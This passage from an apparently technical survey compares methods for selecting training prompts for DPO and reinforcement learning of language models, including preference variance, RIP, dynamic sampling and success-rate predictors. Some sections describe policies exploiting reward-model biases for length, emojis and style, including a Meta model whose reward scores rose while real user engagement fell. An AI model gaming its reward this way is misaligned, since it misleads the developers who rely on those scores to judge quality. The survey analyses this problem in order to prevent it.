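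Xiao and colleagues also tried to make the difficult prompts more useful. Training on easy prompts first and hard ones later didn't help, and neither did picking the chosen response from 20 samples instead of five. They also took chosen responses from a larger model, Llama 3 70B. Doing this for the hardest 20% of prompts made almost no difference, and doing it for the hardest 40% cut the win rate to 26.1%. They conclude that poor chosen responses don't cause the problem. But the last change also made the policy's answers 27% longer, so the larger model's style may have hidden any benefit from its better answers.

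### Low scores that come from the type of prompt

Preference labels don't make scores comparable across prompts, so a reward model can give lower scores to responses for one kind of prompt and still predict every preference correctly. A prompt's low mean score may therefore be unrelated to its difficulty.

Meta ran into this problem with a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model, trained with reinforcement learning and other methods. Each reinforcement learning prompt was an unfinished conversation, and the policy wrote the next reply. The researchers found that the reward model's scores often reflected style and conversation length, and that longer conversations got systematically lower scores. Selecting the conversations with the lowest mean scores therefore over-represented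 roleplay and romance by a factor of four.

A modest difference in scores can cause a small category to be heavily overrepresented. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and the selector takes the lowest tenth. If a small category scores one standard deviation lower than the rest on average, the selector takes 39% of it, about four times the overall rate. A category that makes up 5% of conversations would then fill about a fifth of the training set.

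Xiao and colleagues checked their measure by scoring the same prompts with a second reward model. The two rankings correlated at 0.72, and more than 9,400 prompts were in the hardest quarter of both, compared with about 3,800 expected by chance. The agreement shows that the ranking isn't specific to one reward model, but both models could score the same kinds of prompt lower for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

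Nie and colleagues switched to selecting conversations whose responses had a high variance in score. Adding the same offset to the score of every response to a prompt does not change the variance, so this removes the bias against conversations simply for being long. They also argue that difficult prompts produce a wider range of quality. That is plausible for prompts the policy sometimes handles well, but the variance is low if a prompt is so hard that every response is equally bad. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe selecting prompts with either low scores or high variance, so they may still have used the mean in some cases.

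They report no test of the switch with real users, but they did test another way of choosing prompts. In a randomised comparison, they trained one model on conversations with the latest version of the model and another on conversations with earlier versions. Training on the recent conversations raised "engagement depth", a measure of how much active users engage, by 10.6%. A chat model's prompts include its own earlier replies, so old prompts can become a poor match for the current policy.

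Developers who prefer to select prompts by mean score can compare each prompt only with others of the same category and similar length. The selection then keeps the pool's mix of categories and lengths, so the score affects which roleplay conversations developers use but not how many.

### Preference variance

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, measure the spread of scores through the preferences they imply. They sample $n=5$ responses to a prompt and convert each score difference into a Bradley-Terry probability, $p_{ij}=\sigma(r_i-r_j)$. The preference variance, or PVar, is the variance of these probabilities:

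$$\mathrm{PVar}(x)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(p_{ij}-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

The mean is exactly one half because the sum includes every pair in both orders. PVar is zero when all responses have the same score and approaches 0.25 when every pair is far apart.

Suppose four responses score 0 and the fifth scores 3. Four of the ten pairs differ by 3, which gives a probability of 0.95 and a squared deviation of 0.205. The other six pairs contribute nothing, so PVar is 4 × 0.205 / 10 = 0.082. If two responses score 0 and three score 3, six pairs differ and PVar rises to 0.123. The gap between the best and worst response is 3 in both cases, so a rule based on that gap would rank the two prompts equally.

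When scores are close together, $p_{ij}-\frac12$ is approximately $(r_i-r_j)/4$, so PVar is about one eighth of the ordinary variance of the scores. The two measures differ mainly when scores are far apart, because the probabilities level off near 0 and 1. This limits the influence of a single extreme score, but the effect depends on the reward model's scale. If scores differ only by hundredths, the probabilities stay near $\frac12$ and PVar ranks prompts just as the ordinary variance does.

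The theory behind PVar extends Razin and colleagues' result on reward variance to DPO. Guo and colleagues state that the size of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times $\mathrm{PVar}^{1/3}$, where the PVar is computed from the policy's implicit rewards. This bound can't hold for labelled pairs. At the start of DPO, all implicit rewards are zero, so the PVar is zero too. The bound would then make the first gradient zero, and DPO would never start learning. The mistake is that the proof draws the chosen and rejected responses independently from the policy, without accounting for the labels.

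A similar argument does work with labels. Let $q$ be the probability that the labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. The expected first gradient of the DPO loss is

$$-\beta\,\mathbb E\big[(q-\tfrac12)(g_1-g_2)\big].$$

If the labeller is nearly indifferent between almost all pairs, $q$ is near one half and the average step is small. Low PVar in the labeller's preferences therefore does imply a weak signal at the start.

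In most of Guo and colleagues' experiments, however, the higher-scoring response counts as the winner no matter how small its lead. As in GRPO, a tiny lead can then cause as large a first step as a big one. If high-PVar prompts still work better under these conditions, it is probably because the reward model ranks responses more reliably when their scores differ widely.

To test the rule, Guo and colleagues split two prompt pools by PVar and trained separate policies on the top half, the bottom half and a random half. The table shows the policies' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Chatbot Arena is a collection of real user conversations.

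| Policy | Prompt pool | Top half | Random half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The top half beat the random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points. Standard errors are between one and two points, so most of these differences could individually be due to chance. But the top half did better in all four comparisons and on Arena-Hard, so a small real benefit is likely.

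PVar also did better than choosing the prompts with the largest score gap between any two responses, leading in all six comparisons by an average of 1.1 points. On both datasets, its lead in length-controlled win rate was largest with the middle-sized of three reward models, which doesn't support Guo and colleagues' claim that PVar's advantage grows when the reward model is small and less reliable.

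Their most striking claim is that training on 10% of the data can work better than training on all of it. They used UltraFeedback's existing labels, which they call human but which GPT-4 produced. A policy trained on the tenth of the prompts with the highest PVar had a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for one trained on every prompt. This difference is also close to the standard error. More importantly, they report no run on a random tenth of the prompts, which might have done just as well.

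### RIP and the case for small gaps

Rejecting Instruction Preferences, or RIP, partly reverses the logic of PVar. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, argue that unclear or defective prompts lead to poor responses and also to very different ones, since the policy has to guess what the user wants. They sample up to 64 responses, pair the best with the worst, and keep a prompt only if it passes three tests:

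$$r(x,y_r)\ge\tau_1,\qquad \operatorname{length}(y_r)\ge\tau_2,\qquad r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\le\tau_3.$$

Here $y_c$ is the best response and $y_r$, the rejected response, is the worst. The rejected response must be fairly long and have a fairly high score, and the gap between the two responses' scores must be small. In the main experiment, each threshold was the median for the pool.

Yu and colleagues started with 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and kept 4,538. With DPO, filtering the prompts raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.4% to 57.8% and its Arena-Hard score from 37.9 to 43.1. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 54.3% to 67.7% on AlpacaEval 2, using the thresholds from the smaller model. These gains are much larger than those reported for PVar. The 8B model's answers were slightly shorter with filtering,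 so longer answers don't explain its gains.

The three tests contributed unequally. On WildChat, requiring only that the rejected response have a high score and sufficient length gave a win rate of 57.1%, and adding the gap test raised it by 0.7 points. On HelpSteer2, where people had scored the responses, the best version of RIP used only the length of the rejected response, and it raised the win rate from 25.2% to 34.6%. Most of the evidence for RIP therefore supports removing prompts with poor or short rejected responses, and little of it concerns small gaps.

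The gap test did help when Yu and colleagues used it alone. Training on the half of the prompts with smaller gaps gave a score of 0.185 on a validation set scored by a reward model, compared with 0.183 for all prompts and 0.180 for the half with larger gaps. Their list of best settings gives the rule as a gap *above* 0.042, the opposite of the method they describe, but these results suggest a misprint.

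RIP and PVar can lead to dropping the same prompt, even though they seem to conflict. If 63 of 64 responses score 5 and one accidental refusal scores 0, the gap is 5, so RIP is likely to drop the prompt. PVar is only 0.008 because few pairs include the refusal, so a selector that favors high PVar would drop it too. The results differ when responses are split more evenly between good and bad. Selection by high PVar keeps those prompts for their clear contrast, which RIP treats as a sign of a bad prompt.

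The prompt pools also differ. GPT-4 judged 32% of the WildChat prompts to be low quality, including code fragments and stories without any question. Requiring a high score for the rejected response reduced this share to 8%, while requiring a small gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores reduced it only to 27%. In a pool like this, a low score often means that the prompt is broken rather than hard. Removing broken prompts is useful regardless of how difficulty affects training, but filtering would help less in a cleaner pool.

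RIP also removed every prompt that GPT-4 had refused for safety reasons in at least one of three attempts. These prompts made up 12% of the pool. Refusals tend to be short and to score badly, so a filter on the rejected response removes these prompts. Yu and colleagues suggest that this could make the model safer, but they didn't test its safety. It could also make the model less safe, because the policy is no longer trained to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Guo and colleagues give "How to hack a computer?" as an example of a valuable high-PVar prompt, since some responses comply and others refuse. The two filters can therefore give a model very different training on when to refuse.

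### Why studies disagree about difficult examples

Other studies disagree on whether to select difficult examples. Pre-PPO (2025), a selection method for reinforcement learning, favours prompts with low reward-model scores, which it treats as challenging. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao et al., 2025) finds that overly difficult examples harm preference training, and that the difficulty at which this happens depends on model size. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi et al., 2025) recommends pairs with small implicit reward gaps, which it describes as difficult. Wibisono et al. (2026) used an oracle reward model, which stands in for the true preferences, and found that easier pairs were consistently better.

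| Study | What is "difficult" | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-PPO | A prompt with low scores | Keep difficult prompts |
| Xiao and colleagues | A prompt with a low mean score | Drop the most difficult |
| Gao and colleagues | A pair with a high loss | Drop the most difficult |
| Qi and colleagues | A pair with a small implicit reward gap | Keep difficult pairs |
| Wibisono and colleagues | A pair that is hard under an oracle | Prefer easier pairs |

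A difficult prompt doesn't always produce a pair of responses that is hard to rank. If two responses score −3 and 1, their mean is low (−1), but the better one is obvious. If they score 5.0 and 5.1, the high mean suggests an easy prompt, but the pair is hard to rank. Advice to drop low-scoring prompts is therefore compatible with advice to keep close pairs.

Yu and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by keeping all the prompts but narrowing the gap, choosing the rejected response from the bottom quarter instead of the very bottom. On AlpacaEval 2, this made almost no difference, so the whole gain from RIP seemed to come from dropping prompts. But on Arena-Hard, the new pairs alone gave 2.8 points of RIP's 5.2-point gain, and on WildBench, another benchmark of real user requests, they gave 3.0 of 4.1. The choice of pairs can therefore explain much of what looks like a benefit of prompt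 selection.

High loss and small gap are more closely related. Let $h$ be the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss falls as $h$ rises, from 2.13 at $h=-2$ to 0.69 at $h=0$ and 0.13 at $h=2$. A rule that keeps the pairs with the lowest $h$, including negative values, keeps exactly the pairs with the highest loss. If a small gap instead means that $h$ is close to zero, the rule keeps pairs with a moderate loss and leaves out those whose rejected response has a much higher implicit reward than the chosen one. Its selections could then be consistent with those of a filter that removes only the pairs with the highest loss.

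One reason to remove those pairs is that their labels are more likely to be wrong. Suppose the policy ranks 90% of pairs correctly and 10% of the labels are wrong, independently of the policy's mistakes. The policy's ranking then contradicts the label on 18% of pairs, which are the pairs with $h$ below zero. Half of these are mislabeled and would train the policy toward the wrong ranking, compared with a tenth of all pairs.

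Noise can't explain everything, though. If the policy is right on 95% of pairs, the label is wrong in about two thirds of the cases where they disagree. If noise were the only cause, high-loss pairs should therefore be even worse for a stronger policy. But Gao and colleagues find that larger models can cope with more difficult examples. Wibisono and colleagues' result also points to another cause, because an oracle's labels agree with the preferences that the experiment treats as true. A model may learn more from an easy pair because the difference between a good answer and a bad one is clearer than the difference between two similar answers. This fits Melikidze and colleagues' finding that pairs with a large difference in quality worked best.

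The conflict between Pre-PPO and Xiao and colleagues is harder to explain by different definitions, because both use low scores, but the training method may matter. In Xiao and colleagues' version of DPO, all responses come from the initial policy. If all five responses to a prompt are bad, the policy learns only to prefer a bad answer to a worse one. Reinforcement learning samples new responses throughout training, so a prompt that gets only bad answers at first may get good ones later. Prompts with high scores also leave little room for real improvement, and further training on them may mostly teach the policy to exploit the reward model's errors.

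The starting policy probably matters too, since Xiao and colleagues found that difficult prompts did almost no harm with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Training one policy on the same low-scoring prompts with both DPO and reinforcement learning would separate these explanations. Until someone does this, the case for dropping low-scoring prompts is strongest for DPO with a policy that has had little training, and it doesn't extend to reinforcement learning with a strong policy.

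### When the spread of scores misleads

The variance ignores anything that raises or lowers all the scores for a prompt equally, but not a bias that affects some responses more than others. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of true quality $Q$, an offset for the prompt and a bonus of $c$ for each unit of length $L$. The offset disappears from the variance, but the bonus remains:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=\operatorname{Var}(Q)+c^2\operatorname{Var}(L)+2c\operatorname{Cov}(Q,L).$$

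If a reward model adds 0.5 to the score per 100 words, and length and quality are unrelated, the variance of the scores is the sum of a quality part and a length part. Answers to a request for a short biography may be similar in quality but very different in length, with standard deviations of 0.3 for quality and 200 words for length. Their score variance is 0.09 + 1.00 = 1.09. Answers to a request to settle a dispute between neighbours may be similar in length but vary in quality, with standard deviations of 0.8 for quality and 20 words for length. Their score variance is 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65. Selecting by score variance therefore favours the biography prompt, which mainly trains the policy to write longer answers.

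This kind of selection rule can make a small bias more harmful because it selects the prompts where the bias has the most effect. The same applies to biases toward lists, headings, emojis and flattery. Disagreement between reward models wouldn't reveal a bias that they all share.

Meta's twelfth version shows how this can look in practice, although Nie and colleagues don't link the failure to variance-based selection. A reward model trained on user conversations scored the new version's responses higher 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a test with real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply. Afterwards, the team treated a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

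Nie and colleagues try to prevent such biases before training. They discard preference pairs whose responses differ greatly in length or number of emojis, and they track whether features like these are more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. A developer can make the same comparison on selected and random prompts. If chosen responses are 20% longer than rejected ones on random prompts but 60% longer on selected prompts, the selector is probably responding to length.

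Another option is to estimate the effect of length on the score, subtract it, and compute the variance of what remains. But longer answers are sometimes better, so removing the whole effect of length would also hide real differences in quality on requests for detailed instructions.

Correcting the reward model may not be enough, because the prompts can also carry a style. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so the model could not reward them directly. The policy's average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They conclude that the policy copied and amplified the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The reward model may also have given higher scores to a cheerful tone that tends to come with emojis, and removing the emojis would not remove the tone. Nie and colleagues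 now clean the prompts as well as the reward model's inputs.

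## Filtering prompts by success rate when answers can be checked

When a verifier can check answers, developers can choose prompts by success rate instead of reward-model scores. This avoids relying on scores that depend on style or topic. However, success rates change as the policy learns, and measuring them directly requires the sampling that prompt selection is supposed to avoid.

Developers deal with this in three ways. They estimate every prompt's success rate once before training, sample groups during training and discard the useless ones, or try to predict the success rate before sampling anything.

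### Screening the pool before training

The simplest filter does all its work before the first update:

1. Sample several responses to every prompt in the pool, from the starting policy or another model.
2. Run the verifier and record the share of responses that pass.
3. Keep the prompts whose share lies in a chosen band, such as 20% to 80%.
4. Train on those prompts as usual.

Screening 100,000 prompts with 16 responses each takes 1.6 million responses. The developer can reuse the results in later runs and doesn't have to change the training software. But the estimated success rates apply only to the model that produced the responses, and with a fixed filter, a prompt removed as too hard stays excluded even if it becomes solvable later.

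Bae and colleagues tested this kind of screening in their maths experiments. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate about 1,100 worked solutions, then used GRPO with 16 prompts per step and 16 responses to each prompt. Without any filter, the policy averaged 26.3% on five maths benchmarks. Keeping only the prompts that the starting policy solved 20% to 80% of the time gave the same average. Screening with a stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, raised it to 28.4%.

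Another model's success rates probably worked better than the policy's own because the policy improved during training. When Bae and colleagues compared the models on prompts used in training, the stronger model had a higher success rate than the starting policy but a lower one than the fully trained policy. Prompts of medium difficulty for the stronger model were therefore probably about the right difficulty for the policy partway through training, while those chosen with the starting policy soon became too easy.

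Developers can also repeat the screening during training. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, describe a recipe called Polaris that pauses training at intervals, samples responses to the whole training set with the current policy, and removes the prompts that are now trivial or still intractable. Its difficulty estimates still go out of date between these pauses. In their test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Polaris averaged 38.7% and took 584 GPU-hours, compared with 37.9% and 528 GPU-hours for plain GRPO.

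### Dynamic sampling

*DAPO* (2025) moves the filter into the training loop, a technique it calls dynamic sampling:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the pool.
2. Sample the same number of responses, $G$, to each prompt.
3. Discard the silent groups.
4. Draw more prompts and repeat until there are enough mixed groups for a full training batch.
5. Update the policy on that batch.

This method requires no prior knowledge of the prompts, and its results can't be stale because they come from the current policy. The paper's main argument is that dynamic sampling keeps the number of useful groups in each batch constant. Without filtering, that number falls as the policy improves, because the policy succeeds on every attempt at more of the prompts, and the update becomes noisier.

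DAPO refills the batch with new prompts, so Xu and Ding's formula for its compute use describes a different method, which keeps sampling one prompt until both outcomes appear. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) proposes something closer to that method, giving hard prompts more responses to improve their chance of producing a mixed group. It criticises DAPO's fixed group size for favouring prompts of middling difficulty. With groups of eight, a prompt with a success rate of 0.5 gives a mixed group about 13 times as often as one with a success rate of 0.01. A trainer can combine the two methods by drawing new prompts and giving the hard ones more responses.

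The amount of extra generation that dynamic sampling requires varies from step to step. According to *DAPO*, the extra responses need not slow training, because a synchronised system spends most of its generation time waiting for the longest responses. This is true only if the hardware has spare capacity while it waits. Zhao and colleagues measured 192 seconds of generation per step with DAPO and 104 with GRPO, so the extra responses nearly doubled generation time in their system. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for Chinese school mathematics, reports generating up to three to nine times more samples per batch.

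Silent groups account for only part of this waste, because the last refill usually produces more mixed groups than the batch can hold, and the trainer discards the surplus. In a small test by Sha and colleagues, DAPO generated an average of 8,256 responses per run. Of these, 3,325 were in silent groups and 1,091 were in surplus mixed groups, leaving 3,840 (47%) to train the policy.

Confucius3-Math saves the surplus groups and uses them in the next batch. Those responses come from a slightly older policy, so in theory the update should correct for the difference. Confucius3-Math omits this correction because it made little difference when tested. Reusing surplus groups therefore improves training with little extra work, provided that the responses are only a step or so old.

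### Keeping only the middle of the range

Dynamic sampling removes only the groups that give no signal at all. Bae and colleagues use a similar refill procedure but also discard groups whose share of passes lies outside a chosen band. Their software takes the least-visited prompts first and samples many of them in parallel, adding each acceptable group to the batch as it finishes. They tested five symmetric bands and several one-sided ones on the 3B model:

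| Groups kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All groups (plain GRPO) | 26.3% |
| More than 0%, less than 100% passes | 28.1% |
| 10% to 90% | 28.4% |
| 20% to 80% | 29.8% |
| 30% to 70% | 30.1% |
| 40% to 60% | 29.9% |
| One-sided bands | 23.8% to 25.9% |

The paper reports an average of 27.3% for the second row, but the row's five benchmark scores average 28.1%. With this correction, nearly half of the best filter's 3.8-point gain comes from dropping silent groups, and the rest comes from narrowing the band.

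The exact ranking of the bands is uncertain. The 3B model never solves more than four of the 30 AIME problems, so its ten-point gain on that benchmark is only three more correct answers. If AIME is excluded from the average, the band from 10% to 90% does almost no better than plain GRPO. The averages for the three narrowest bands differ by only 0.3 points, less than the effect of one AIME problem.

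The one-sided results also suggest a lot of noise. Replacing only the groups in which every response failed gave 24.9%, which is worse than plain GRPO, even though the policy should learn nothing from such groups. Bae and colleagues argue that training needs a balance between reinforcing good responses and penalising bad ones. Another possible reason is that their reward also depended on format and language, so a group of wrong answers could still have unequal rewards. The difference may also be due to chance, since the results table doesn't show the spread between runs.

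The filter also worked on a 7B model, which averaged 39.6% with plain GRPO, 39.9% with silent groups dropped, and 41.8% with prompts limited to the 30% to 70% band. The gain of "up to +12%" in the paper's abstract matches this model's improvement over its starting point on AMC, a set of competition problems. The filter's lead over plain GRPO there was 4.8 points.

Narrow bands require more responses per update. With the 40% to 60% band, the 3B model passed plain GRPO's best validation result in less than half as many updates and in less time, but filling its batches took so many responses that the whole run could take longer. With 16 responses per prompt, only groups with 7, 8 or 9 passes qualify, and a prompt with a success rate of 0.5 produces such a group only 55% of the time.

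The filter also makes the training problems harder over time without a planned schedule. Bae and colleagues collected the batches from a filtered run and tested the initial and final policies on them. The later batches were harder for both policies than the earlier ones, even though the policy in training solved about half of each batch.

### Predicting success before sampling

Dynamic sampling pays for a group before finding out that it is useless. A predictor tries to avoid that cost:

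1. Estimate the success rate of each candidate prompt without sampling new responses to it.
2. Choose the prompts most likely to produce mixed groups.
3. Sample responses to those prompts only, and update the policy.
4. Use the results to improve the estimates for the next step.

The main methods differ in where the first estimate comes from.

| Method | Basis of the estimate | Extra cost | When the estimate fails |
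|---|---|---|---|
| GRESO | The prompt's own recent groups | Almost none | The prompt is new, or its last visit was long ago |
| MoPPS | A Bayesian estimate from the prompt's past results | Almost none | Old results outweigh recent ones |
| DOTS | The policy's results on similar questions | Responses to a reference set | Similar questions differ in difficulty |
| PCL | A value model that predicts success | Training and running another model | The value model is untrained or lags behind the policy |
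| ThinkPrior | A smaller model's results, then the policy's own | One pass over the pool | The smaller model has different strengths |

GRESO skips prompts at random, with a higher chance of skipping those whose sampled answers recently all received the same reward. It never rules a prompt out completely, so a previously unsolved problem can still be sampled once the model becomes able to solve it.

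MoPPS keeps a probability distribution over each prompt's success rate. A common choice is the Beta distribution, whose two parameters act as counts of passes and failures. If both counts start at 1 and the policy passes two of eight attempts, the counts become 3 and 7, and the estimated success rate is 30%. A running count can be inaccurate because it mixes results from different versions of the policy. If the policy passes one of eight attempts on each of three visits and then all eight on the fourth, the counts are 12 and 22. The estimate is 35%, although the policy has probably learned to solve the problem. Giving older results less weight reduces this error but leaves less data for the estimate.

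DOTS can estimate the success rate of a prompt that the policy has never tried. The policy first answers a small reference set of questions. For any other question, DOTS averages the success rates on the reference set, giving more weight to questions with similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. If three reference questions have success rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the estimate is 0.33. The estimate can be wrong when similarly worded questions differ in difficulty, such as two geometry problems where one takes two steps and the other takes ten.

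PCL uses a separate model to predict success, and Zhao and colleagues' method, DEPO, does too. DEPO adds two outputs to BERT, a small, older language model. One predicts the policy's success rate on a question, and the other predicts how unlikely the question's wording is under the policy. The predictor learns from the responses that GRPO generates anyway. DEPO doesn't filter prompts for the first 100 steps, because an untrained predictor would discard good ones. After that, it trains the policy only on prompts with predicted success rates between 20% and 80%.

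Predictors of this kind tend to give every question a score close to the average, which makes them useless as filters. Zhao and colleagues counter this with a loss term that penalises the predictor when it fails to rate a harder question as clearly harder than an easier one. Removing the term lowered the 1.5B policy's average score from 39.4% to 38.8%.

Even with this term, DEPO filtered out only about half of the uninformative prompts. It took about 530 GPU-hours, almost the same as plain GRPO, and scored 1.5 points higher with the 1.5B policy. With a 7B policy, its lead ranged from 0.3 to 1.5 points across three prompt pools. The gain was smallest on the pool with the most prompts near the policy's level, where random sampling already works well.

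### Prompts with no history

Predictors based on a prompt's past results have no data at the start of training. In Sha and colleagues' main experiment, the pool had 250 maths problems and the trainer used eight per step, so trying every problem once would take 32 of the run's 60 steps. During the first ten steps, 42.5% of groups were silent with MoPPS and 41.3% with GRESO, compared with 37.9% with random selection.

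ThinkPrior, their own method, fills this gap by having Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answer every question 16 times before training. Because this is a different model from the policy, its 16 results count as only about four. If it passes 4 of 16 attempts, the prompt starts with about 1 success and 3 failures. If the policy later passes 6 of 8, the counts become 7 and 5, and the estimated success rate rises from 25% to 58%. The selector takes the prompts with the highest $U(p)$, the chance of a mixed group, averaged over the plausible success rates. In the first ten steps, ThinkPrior reduced the share of silent groups to 13.8%.

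Sha and colleagues also used ThinkPrior to choose the candidates for dynamic sampling. This reduced the number of responses generated per run from 8,256 to 7,381, with the same accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 maths problems. The preliminary pass took 4,000 responses and each run saved about 875, so it takes about five runs to make up for the preliminary pass if all responses use the same amount of compute. It takes fewer if the smaller model's responses use less.

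The initial estimates can also exclude useful prompts. If the smaller model passes half its attempts on a problem, that prompt starts with a score of 0.89 and still scores 0.68 after the larger policy passes eight out of eight attempts. A problem that the smaller model never solved starts at about 0.001, so a selector that always takes the highest scores will almost never choose it in a short run, even though the larger policy may be able to solve it. Reserving a few places in each batch for random prompts would fix this while displacing few high-scoring prompts.

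### Keeping predictions up to date

In *DARE*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly these estimates become unreliable. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with several predictors and compared the predictors' estimates with fresh samples from the current policy. The predictors included an embedding method like DOTS, a Bayesian method like MoPPS, and one that reused the prompt's last result. Their errors began to grow after about 40 steps. Prompts with a predicted success rate of 50% often had a true rate far from that.

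More accurate estimates of success rate made training faster but had little effect on the final result. Each selector chose prompts with a predicted success rate of 50%, and the trained policies scored between 67.9% and 69.8% on MATH500, compared with 67.4% for random selection. The largest gain over random selection was 12 problems out of 500. One of the two best scores came from asking the policy to judge each question's difficulty, although this gave less accurate estimates than the embedding and Bayesian methods.

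Zhou and colleagues' own method corrects old results instead of discarding them. It stores past responses and weights each one by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Suppose a prompt has two stored passes and two stored fails, and the current policy is three times as likely as the old one to generate each passing response but equally likely to generate each failing one. The weights are 3, 3, 1 and 1, so the estimated success rate rises from 50% to 75%. If every stored response failed, the estimate stays at zero whatever the weights are, so the trainer still needs to sample such prompts occasionally.

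Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Train at the Moving Edge*, check old estimates with a quick test of the current policy. They found that among prompts of middling difficulty, the largest gradients came from those with high response entropy, meaning that the policy was uncertain about each next word as it wrote its answer. Prompts also moved in and out of this useful group during training. Their method, HIVE, therefore selects in two stages:

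1. Use each prompt's past results and response entropy to draw a set of candidates. A run of silent groups lowers a prompt's chance of selection.
2. Pass each candidate question through the current policy, without generating an answer, and measure how uncertain the policy is about each next word of the question.
3. Keep the half of the candidates with the highest uncertainty, and sample responses only for those.

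If the first stage uses a factor of 0.5 for each silent group, three in a row reduce that part of a prompt's score to 0.125. The score never falls below 0.01, so the prompt can still return. The trainer lowers the factor when there are more silent groups than its target and raises it when there are fewer. The second stage takes 0.82 seconds per step, less than 0.4% of the total.

The second stage takes little compute because it measures uncertainty about the question instead of the success rate. The two can differ, since a question about an oddly named village may have unpredictable wording but an easy answer. Wu and colleagues prove that uncertainty about the question ranks prompts in the same order as uncertainty about the answer, but only if the two are roughly linearly related. The rule also rejects half the candidates at every step, even if all of them are good.

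They compared HIVE with four alternatives on six maths benchmarks. The table shows average scores.

| Policy | Dynamic sampling | Filtering before training | GRESO | PCL | HIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.4% | 46.9% | 48.1% | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.9% | 50.4% | 59.4% | 53.6% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 34.1% | 24.5% | 33.9% | 31.0% | 34.4% |
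| Qwen3-4B-Base | 54.1% | 50.7% | 54.2% | 50.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.8% | 51.6% | 58.6% | 52.0% | 59.7% |

For each policy, GRESO, PCL and filtering before training generated about the same number of responses, between 1.6 and 6.3 million. GRESO scored 1.2 to 9.4 points higher than filtering before training, which is good evidence that success-rate estimates should be updated as the policy changes. Dynamic sampling generated 1.5 to 2.3 times as many responses as GRESO and scored similarly.

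HIVE's advantage over GRESO is smaller. It generated about 6% fewer responses with three of the policies, 19% fewer with Llama and 38% fewer with the 7B model, and its scores were slightly higher. Its lead in score over dynamic sampling with the 7B model comes almost entirely from MATH500, where HIVE scored 93.0% and dynamic sampling 82.9%. On the other five benchmarks, the difference averages 0.2 points. These results therefore support using HIVE to reduce sampling, but not to train a better model.

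### Where to put the cut-offs

The calculations based on $p(1-p)$ and $U(p)$ support a band centred on 50%, but not all published systems use one. *ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) keeps only prompts on which at least half of the responses are wrong. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also favours harder prompts in a recipe for a 32-billion-parameter model.

| Recipe | When it filters | Success rates it keeps |
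|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | During training | Above 0% and below 100% |
| *Confucius3-Math* | During training | Above 0% and below 100% |
| Bae and colleagues, best result | During training | 30% to 70% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Before sampling, from predictions | 20% to 80% |
| Zhang and Stratos | During training | Up to 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues (QUBRIC) | Before training | 20% to 50% |

The best upper limit on pass rate seems to depend on the training algorithm. ReNCE divides each group into its best responses and the rest, then makes each of the best more probable relative to the rest, without computing advantages. Zhang and Stratos used it to train Qwen3-4B with eight responses per prompt. Keeping only prompts with a pass rate of at most 50% gave an average of 63.0% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 58.9% when they dropped only silent groups. With DAPO, the same change made almost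 no difference, giving 61.5% with the 50% limit and 61.8% without it.

Zhang and Stratos suggest that easy prompts give ReNCE too little contrast. If seven of eight responses pass, ReNCE can compare each passing response with only one failure. Their run with the looser limit improved at first and then got worse. DAPO's advantages account for how many responses passed, which may be why it handles easy prompts better. A developer who uses GRPO or DAPO therefore has little reason to copy ReNCE's limit.

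ReNCE also permanently removes any prompt when more than 80% of its responses pass, to avoid spending compute on it again. With eight responses, this means seven or eight passes. A prompt with a true success rate of 60% has an 11% chance of reaching that threshold each time it is sampled, so some prompts will be removed by chance.

As written, the published algorithm can also remove a problem that the model got wrong every time. It counts the responses that share the highest reward in the group, and a wrong answer in the required format earns 0.1. If all eight answers are wrong but correctly formatted, they all share the highest reward, so the algorithm treats the problem as mastered and removes it. The actual code may handle this case differently. A filter should count correct answers separately from any points for format.

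QUBRIC tests three pass-rate bands outside mathematics. It trains models on open-ended requests, using a language model to check each response against a rubric, a list of specific criteria such as whether the response mentions a certain cause. Before training, Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts with a pass rate between 20% and 50% under the starting policy. They later repeated the training with two other bands. The scores below are for difficult prompts and creative writing, both from the Arena-Hard benchmark, and for PLawBench, a set of Chinese legal tasks.

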